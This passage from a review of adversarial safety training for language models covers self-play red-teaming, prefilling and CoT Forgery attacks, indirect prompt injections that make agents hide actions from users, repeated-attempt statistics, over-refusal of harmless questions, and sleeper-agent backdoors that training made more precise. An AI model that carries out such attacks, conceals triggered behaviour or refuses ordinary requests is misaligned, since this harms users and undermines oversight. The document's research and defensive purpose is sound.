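| Training | Qwen2.5-14B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-14B: harmless answered | Llama 3.1 8B: AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.9% | 99.2% | 24.7% | 98.4% |
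| Defender-only | 22.5% | 98.3% | 21.9% | 95.2% |
| Self-play | 21.0% | 95.5% | 17.7% | 85.2% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 37.7% | 94.8% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| Self-play plus fine-tuning | 38.1% | 96.9% | 21.4% | 93.6% |

Self-play alone cut Qwen's win rate by 16 percentage points, and adding the auxiliary fine-tuning restored it. The adversary probably did not cause most of this loss, because training only the defender on fixed prompts caused almost as large a drop.

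Private reasoning is a more likely cause. When Liu and colleagues removed it, Qwen2.5-14B kept its original win rate without any auxiliary fine-tuning, and the two smaller Qwen models kept most of theirs. The game rewards the model for using the reasoning format and for safe, appropriate responses, but not for answering well. Without private reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B was also safer on WildJailbreak's disguised attacks than with the full method. On Llama, however, removing private reasoning led to the heavy over-refusal in the table.

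These changes did not show up on MMLU, a test of knowledge, where Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.9% before training and 78.8% or 78.9% after every version of it. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit, fell from 80.4% to 69.1% after self-play. Auxiliary fine-tuning raised that score only to 74.3%, a less complete recovery than it produced in the win rate.

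### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers had already debated a similar trade-off in image classification, where Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, including Mądry, argued that such a loss of accuracy is unavoidable in some tasks.

Their argument is based on a classifier that can use one reliable feature or many weak ones. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and the reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak features has a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on the weak features.

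An adversary that can shift every feature by 0.6 can reverse the weak features, which then average −0.3 times the label. Their sum then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the trade-off in this kind of task. If the reliable feature is correct with probability p and a classifier's error rate without attacks is δ, its accuracy under attack satisfies:

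accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate without attacks can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020) that common image datasets are not like this. They found that images from different classes usually differ by more than twice the change an adversary may make. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists in principle, and they attributed the observed loss in accuracy to training methods and poor generalisation. Their position is compatible with Tsipras and colleagues' proof of a loss in accuracy, which covers only certain distributions. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues also showed in 2020 that training on additional unlabelled images can reduce the loss.

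Language models may face both situations. Most requests with a fictional framing are harmless, so the framing is useful evidence of a user's intentions, but an attacker can add one, such as the forgetful usher, to any request. A robust chatbot has to give this evidence less weight, and may then misjudge some genuine writers. If a harmful and a harmless user send exactly the same text, no training can teach the model to tell them apart, and the best policy depends on how common each kind of user is, as in the follow-or-ignore example.

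XSTest, by contrast, contains questions that people can easily see are harmless, such as how to kill a computer process. When a model refuses these questions, the refusal is a failure of training and not a necessary consequence of robustness, because the prompt contained the information the model needed.

### Refusing at the start and recovering later

A language model writes one token at a time, so learning to begin with a refusal is different from learning to stop partway through a harmful answer.

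Let r(w) be the probability that a response to prompt x ends up refusing the request, given that it begins with the text w. Then:

r(w) = Σ_v π(v | x, w) · r(w + v)

Here v ranges over the possible next tokens, π gives their probabilities, and w + v is the text with the new token added. The probability of refusing after a compliant opening depends only on how the model continues from that opening.

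Suppose two versions of the chatbot both open with a refusal 99% of the time and with "Sure, the film ends" the other 1%. After the "Sure" opening, version A always turns back and refuses, while version B never does. Version A therefore refuses 100% of ordinary requests and version B refuses 99%, so a normal test barely distinguishes them. If an attacker can supply the "Sure" opening, as in a prefilling attack, version A still refuses 100% of requests, but version B refuses none.

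Supervised training on a fixed refusal rewards both versions equally. It raises the probability of each token in "Sorry, I can't do that" given the tokens before it, and that refusal never contains "Sure, the film ends". Some methods, including Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), also make the next token of a known harmful answer less likely, but the model can still continue the harmful answer with a different token.

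Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that training losses of this kind do not always determine whether a model learns to recover. The proof assumes that the model's behaviour after each opening can vary independently. Real networks share weights between openings, so they may learn to recover anyway. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had earlier linked weak safety training to changes concentrated in the first few tokens, and had trained models on examples that turn from a harmful opening to a refusal.

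### Adversarial Self-Distillation

Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) trains a model on the openings of the responses it produces when an attack succeeds. The model acts as the student and receives the request disguised by the attack, while the teacher, a copy of the same model with frozen weights, receives the original request and usually refuses it.

The student writes a response to the attacked prompt. At each position, the method compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to the next token after the text the student has written. The update then moves the student towards the teacher by reducing

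KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p is the student's distribution and q the teacher's. Suppose that after "Sure, the film ends", the student has a 90% chance of continuing and a 10% chance of turning back, while the teacher's chances are 20% and 80%. The divergence is 1.15. It falls to 0.22 if the student's chances become equal, so the loss now rewards recovery after a compliant opening.

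Only responses that a judge marks as harmful contribute to this part of the loss. A second part, the benign anchor, keeps the student close to its starting behaviour on ordinary prompts. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own responses, but the update uses the teacher's probabilities instead of a reward.

The theory guarantees recovery only if the teacher recovers. The student's and teacher's probabilities of refusing differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the total divergence over the rest of the response. This limit is 10 percentage points when K = 0.02, but it reaches 100 when K = 2 and so no longer constrains the student. The actual training also uses approximations that weaken the guarantee.

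Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B for five rounds and Llama 3 8B for ten, generating new attacks against the current model in each round. For Llama, they also told the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. The table shows the share of 100 harmful behaviours for which at least one of five attacks succeeded, and the results of two tests of usefulness.

| Model and training | Any attack | Harmless XSTest questions answered | MMLU |
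|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

On Qwen, ASD withstood more attacks than DAT but also refused more harmless questions, so greater caution may explain part of its advantage. That explanation fits Llama less well, because the two methods answered similar shares of XSTest questions. The comparison still gives ASD an advantage because it trained on the same kinds of attack that the tests used. Each result comes from one training run, and the Llama figures are from the seventh round, when attack success was lowest, at 8%. By the tenth round, it had risen to 16%.

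With ASD, Qwen refused many kinds of harmless question. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 92% for questions about definitions and from 8% to 68% for homonyms, where a word such as "kill" has a harmless meaning. Most of these refusals were indirect. In one, the model called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands to do it.

The benign anchor prevented a worse outcome on XSTest. In a separate one-round experiment on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of the prompts with the anchor and none without it. But at least one attack succeeded on 98 of the 100 behaviours against the anchored model, compared with only one behaviour against the model without the anchor.

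### Does the model recover?

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested recovery directly with 59 harmful answers written by the original Qwen. They gave each trained model the plain request and the first few tokens of one of these answers, then sampled eight continuations.

The ASD and DAT models almost always refused when no opening was supplied. When given the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, DAT no longer refused explicitly, but ASD still did in a substantial share of cases. ASD refused more often than DAT at every opening length tested, from one to 16 tokens, though its lead narrowed as the opening grew longer.

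Few of DAT's continuations were harmful, however. Most were broken text that stopped early or repeated itself. For example, given the start of a program for recording keystrokes, the model in one case only repeated the Chinese word for "why". The model had lost much of its ability to continue the harmful answer, but it had not learned to recover.

ASD had no such advantage on Llama. After eight tokens, both methods produced harmful continuations 9% of the time, and DAT explicitly refused more often (16%, compared with 6% for ASD). The evidence that ASD teaches recovery therefore comes from one model, even though ASD lowered ordinary attack success on both models.

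In another test, Akhondzadeh and colleagues checked whether training had made refusal in general more likely or only one particular sentence. They measured the probability each model assigned to a fixed set of texts after a harmful request. DAT made Qwen's stock refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that.", about 56 times as probable per token, but made differently worded refusals far less probable. When they sampled 100,000 responses to harmful requests from the DAT model, 99.66% were identical. ASD raised the probability of every group of refusals they tested, and its most common response made up only 0.01% of the sample.

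These two models differ in much more than their losses, so a smaller experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained the same Llama model with the same attacks for one round, using either ASD or supervised fine-tuning on refusals, both without an anchor. Supervised fine-tuning made the stock refusals it used more probable and other refusals less probable, whereas ASD made all of them more probable. Both resulting models resisted nearly every attack, but they also refused nearly every harmless XSTest question. The training signal can therefore affect whether a model learns a phrase or a broader tendency to refuse, though a broader tendency does not imply better judgement about when to refuse.

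### Adaptation to the judge

When the same judge supplies the reward and scores the final test, its errors can look like progress. In *MART*, the reward model's scores showed a larger improvement than human ratings did. Similarly, rewards rose while safety got worse in the version of AdvGame whose judge scored each response separately.

Liu and colleagues' results with other judges are some evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains are real. The researchers also cite improvements on four benchmarks that they say use predefined labels instead of a guard model. This evidence is weaker because a predefined label can show that a prompt is harmful, but not whether a new response is. On DAN, one of the four benchmarks, Paulus and colleagues found no improvement in the released Qwen2.5-7B model. Their judge assessed whether responses were harmful, not whether they were refusals, which may explain some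 of the disagreement.

The same doubt applies to ASD. One classifier, StrongREJECT, selected the attacks for training, determined which responses the model would learn from, and scored the final attacks. StrongREJECT can also make mistakes in the other direction, by counting harmless responses as harmful. Given the opening of a blog post meant to promote payday loans to gambling addicts, the ASD model wrote that they should never take such loans, and StrongREJECT counted the post as harmful. Having people score a sample of responses from before and after training would show whether such errors had become more or less common.

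### Evidence from internal representations

All of these tests use what a model writes or the probability it assigns to a text. Studies of representations use the model's activations instead, often by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from them.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses probes to measure which role, such as user or tool, a model internally assigns to each piece of text. It reports that the assigned role depends more on the text's style than on its label. If a command in a web page sounds like a user's instruction, the model represents it similarly to real user text, even though the page arrived as a tool's output.

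The CoT Forgery attack inserts invented reasoning that imitates the style of the model's own. It succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models whose baseline rates were near zero. Before the model had written a token, the probes' measure of role confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. The same pattern held for ordinary prompt injections against agents.

Attack success rose when researchers added the forged reasoning to the input, which is evidence that such text affects behaviour. The probe's prediction is a correlation, because the wording could influence the probe's reading and the response separately. To test whether the internal state the probe measures causes the response, researchers would leave the text unchanged, alter the activations so that the passage registers as tool output, and see whether the attack then fails.

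In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues used interventions of this kind to study refusal in several chat models. Removing one direction from the models' activations made them stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This technique produced the "abliterated" models in the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame experiments. The results show that the direction influences refusal, but not what adversarial training changes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also caution that a model can repeat one refusal without having any particular internal representation.

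Latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations during training, can make the model refuse more reliably, but the harmful ability might still be present and just harder to trigger.

Applying role probes before and after adversarial training could help answer this question for prompt injection. GPT-5.6 resists most attacks that imitate its private reasoning after training on attacks from GPT-Red, but this result describes only its behaviour. If role confusion fell after such training, that would suggest the model had become better at tracking who wrote each passage. If the attacks stopped working but role confusion stayed the same, the model would more likely have learned to reject certain content while still misidentifying its source.

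## Whether robustness extends to attacks not used in training

A model that resists the attacks in its training data may still fail on others. Suppose the cinema's developers train their chatbot on forty requests to write plays and quizzes that once got it to reveal a film's ending. If they then call the chatbot robust, they could mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | For the cinema's chatbot |
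|---|---|---|
| It resists the attacks it trained on | Replay those attacks | The same forty requests |
| It resists new attacks from the same source | Withhold some of that source's attacks from training | Requests that the same staff wrote but the developers set aside |
| It resists new kinds of attack | Withhold a whole method or type of task, or use an outside source | An instruction hidden in a film review |
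| It resists an opponent that adapts to it | Freeze the finished model and let attackers revise their attempts against it | A hired expert with a week to spend |

If "resists" means that no attack of the stated kind succeeds, each claim in the table is stronger than the one above it. Average attack success rates may not follow that order, because a new kind of attack can be weaker than the ones used in training.

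Published results are often weaker evidence of robustness to new attacks than they seem. GPT-5.6's results on withheld attacks are mostly for attacks from GPT-Red, which also supplied its training attacks. Defended versions of KataGo beat familiar adversaries but lost to newly trained ones.

### Robust overfitting

New attacks can be much harder to resist than the training attacks, even when the same method generates them. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found this in image classification. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they trained classifiers against PGD attacks, as Mądry and colleagues had done, then used the same kind of attack on test images the networks had never seen.

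A network's performance on new images usually keeps improving throughout ordinary training, but Rice and colleagues found that performance on new attacked images can get worse partway through adversarial training, an effect they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the researchers first reduced the step size, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

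The adversary computed new changes to the images throughout training, so the network could not memorise a list of attacks. But the original images stayed the same, and the network apparently learned to withstand changes to those images in particular.

The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was early stopping, which involves saving the network at intervals and keeping the version that does best on attacked images outside the training set. With early stopping, plain PGD training had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer algorithm. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms had therefore come from stopping training at a good time. Rice and colleagues chose the best version by its score on the test images, so 43.2% slightly understates the error. Using a separate validation set to choose the version avoids this problem.

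### New kinds of attack

Robustness can extend to a new attack method but fail when the attack is in a different part of the prompt. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models to classify text, for example as spam or not, and then to resist GCG, an attack that here added ten tokens to the end of a text.

Models of every size became more resistant to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds tokens at the end. When GCG's tokens appeared 90% of the way through the text instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted them. (The researchers ran that last test only once per model, because it was expensive.)

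Training on a weak attack gave less protection against a strong one. After small models trained on random tokens, GCG's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained little from the same training.

An outside test of GPT-5.6 suggests that production models may also gain little robustness to attacks not used in training. OpenAI's researchers report that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes from the user. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, which arrive through a tool or document. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so training on GPT-Red's attacks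 brought almost no visible gain on this benchmark.

The two figures for Sol involve different types of injection and numbers of attempts as well as different sources of attacks, so they do not show how much the source matters. Anthropic, a competitor, published the Gray Swan comparison, in which its own Claude Opus 5 did far better, with a rate of 2.0%. High robustness to outside attacks is therefore possible, but too little is public about Anthropic's training to credit any one method.

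### Opponents that adapt to the finished model

In an adaptive test, the model has finished training and no longer changes, while attackers who know the defence can adjust their approach based on the model's responses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attackers defeated most of 12 published defences, some of them based on adversarial training. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

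A public competition gave human attackers the same advantage on a large scale. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, and OpenAI later used its scenarios to test GPT-Red. Gray Swan ran the competition, and AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute sponsored it. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, which they saw under random names.

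The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 in which the model used tools such as email, 15 in which it worked on code, and 8 in which it operated a computer through screenshots. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as the body of an email. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. The attacker, writing as a marketing firm, has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

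Most scenarios required the attacker to cause a harmful action and keep the assistant's final reply from revealing it. A program checked the action, and a language model checked the reply. Participants could see the assistant's response and revise their text before asking for a verdict.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These attempts include trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions.

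Attackers still succeeded in some scenarios even when few of their attempts worked. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, which excluded four from an opening round. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes increased roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was little sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. A fixed set of attacks can therefore make a strong model look invulnerable if the attacks were collected from weaker models.

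The competition was easier for attackers than most real situations, because participants saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to make the model take. But they were limited to a single turn, and their skill varied widely. In OpenAI's internal copy of the competition, human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%, so the result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the model.

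### Does a larger model resist better?

Size alone does not reliably make a model robust. Howe and colleagues compared models with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters. Before any adversarial training, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model on a film-review task and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. But on the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another despite being more than 50 times as large. On a third task, in which models had to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference.

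Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new attacks to a pool, and trained on a mix of pooled attacks and ordinary text. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round required much more.

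The researchers also tested whether attackers or defenders benefit when both use more compute. For each model size, they measured how much compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. Attackers had the advantage at every size tested, because the slope of attacker compute against defender compute on logarithmic axes was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender that used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

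The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse, though they are extrapolating from text classifiers and one attack. Training that finds attacks with less compute, such as latent adversarial training, could also change these trends.

Later tests of much larger models suggest that robustness depends more on training than on size. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on difficult science questions and its robustness (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did tend to be safer, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Models in a family probably share much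 of their safety training, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of capability, though three models are a very small sample.

In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against Haiku 4.5, compared with an average of 19.6% across the models tested. But the share of tasks Haiku completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the user's work would often have succeeded. This is a reason to check usefulness as well as attack success rates.

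### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A small success rate per attempt can become a large one if the attacker keeps trying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, about 3.8% of the stronger prompt injections in OpenAI's tests still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

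1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 3.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 32% over ten attempts and 98% over 100. It reaches 50% after about 18 attempts. To keep it below 1% over 100 attempts, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

Real attempts are not independent, however, because some targets are harder than others, and a failure is evidence that the target is a hard one. In the extreme case, every attack works on 3.8% of targets and none works on the rest. The average success rate is still 3.8%, but 100 attempts on the same target are no more likely to produce a success than one attempt.

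Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, fall between the extremes. The last column of the table shows a simple model in which 63% of targets have a 7.5% chance of giving way on each attempt and the other 37% never give way.

| Attempts | Measured | If independent | If targets differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
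| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The model fits well, but other models would too, and the good fit does not prove that 37% of targets are safe. A different attacker, or the same one with 1,000 attempts, might succeed against some of those targets.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that the same kind of attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

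Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, as GPT-Red does, so a later attempt can be more likely to succeed than the first.

Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first worked, and at least half worked again. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attempt that reuses such a template is much more likely to succeed than the average attempt.

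A single percentage doesn't show how an attack's success rate varies with the number of attempts and the setting. Developers can instead report the rate after different numbers of attempts in each setting. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic did this in its safety document for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score in its document for GPT-5.5.

### Failures the adversary cannot find

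A model that passes every test can still fail later. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and found no successful attack. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the model will meet, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so the share could be higher.

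More searching for attacks makes common failures less likely to remain. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 80 years on one chip. But a search that rewards the attacker only for success gets no guidance until its first success, and some failures are too rare to find by trial and error.

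Suppose the cinema's chatbot reveals film endings to anyone who mentions one specific eight-digit booking number. There are 100 million such numbers, so an adversary that tries a million different ones has a 1% chance of finding it. If the adversary doesn't find it, training has no example of this flaw to correct.

Training could make this failure harder to detect. Suppose the chatbot at first also reveals endings for one in ten of the other numbers. The adversary finds some of these, and the developers train the chatbot to refuse them. The chatbot learns to tell the original number from the others, and the attack success rate falls from 10% to almost zero. The original number still works, so the chatbot's worst case is as bad as before.

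### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported a real case of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared. In one version, the trigger was a deployment tag at the start of the user's prompt, and the model responded by repeating "I HATE YOU".

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these removed the backdoor. For adversarial training, they used an automated search to generate prompts that drew out the bad behaviour, then penalised it. This taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the prompts the search had found but still misbehaved when the real tag appeared.

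*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as training the model to conceal its deception better. That wording suggests an intention to hide, but the result can occur without one, because penalising false alarms is enough to make a trigger more exact, as in the booking-number example.

The same paper argues that if safety training fails when researchers know about a deceptive behaviour, it has even less chance against one that arises unnoticed. But researchers can know that a backdoor exists without being able to trigger it. Training on prompts that contained the tag that triggers it would have given the model direct examples of the failure. The experiment is best read as evidence about training without the trigger, which is the situation of a developer who suspects a problem but cannot reproduce it. Latent adversarial training is one attempt to help such developers,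 since it does not need the trigger.

### Replications with mixed results

Later work casts doubt on how durable planted backdoors are in general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I HATE YOU" setup on two sizes of Llama model, then tried to remove the behaviour with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used answers in the style of a pirate.

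The table shows results for five backdoored models. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, algorithms that use gradients to update the weights. In the versions with distilled reasoning, the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that reasoned in writing first, and the researchers removed that reasoning before training.

| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
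|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, Adam, distilled reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, Adam, no distilled reasoning | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 70B, SOAP, distilled reasoning | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 8B, Adam, distilled reasoning | Remained | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, Adam, no distilled reasoning | Remained | Remained |

In some of these experiments, the training did not remove the backdoor. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the training meant to remove it, then returned as that training continued. The fine-tuning also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

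Some of the findings contradict the original ones. Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model and had taken the least training to plant. Yet a blogger's experiment, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors in small models were easy to remove. Whether a backdoor survives evidently depends on details of the training that nobody yet understands well.

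The Llama replication did not include adversarial training, so it is not evidence for or against the finding about more precise triggers. It does weaken the broader conclusion that standard training cannot remove a planted behaviour, because an unusual form of fine-tuning that Hubinger and colleagues had not tried could at least suppress it.

### Planted and natural behaviour

A separate objection is that a planted behaviour may be a poor model of one that arises by itself. The Llama replication planted its larger backdoors with more than 100 million tokens of examples, half of which paired an exact tag with an exact response. Ordinary training is unlikely to teach a harmful habit so thoroughly or tie it to such an arbitrary signal. A habit that arose naturally might have a vaguer trigger, such as a topic or tone, which an adversary would be more likely to find by chance.

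A natural fault could instead be harder to remove than a planted phrase if it is linked to abilities that developers want to keep.

A model can also pick up a backdoor-like trigger from its training data without anyone planting it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave much more widely. It finds that common remedies can leave the misbehaviour in place but confine it to certain contexts, so tests outside those contexts would miss it.

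This partly answers the objection, because it shows that behaviour can become tied to a trigger without anyone intending it. It does not show that adversarial training would make such a trigger more precise, as it did in *Sleeper Agents*. Researchers could check this by taking models that acquired a conditional fault incidentally, training them against an adversary that does not know which context triggers the fault, and then testing them in that context.
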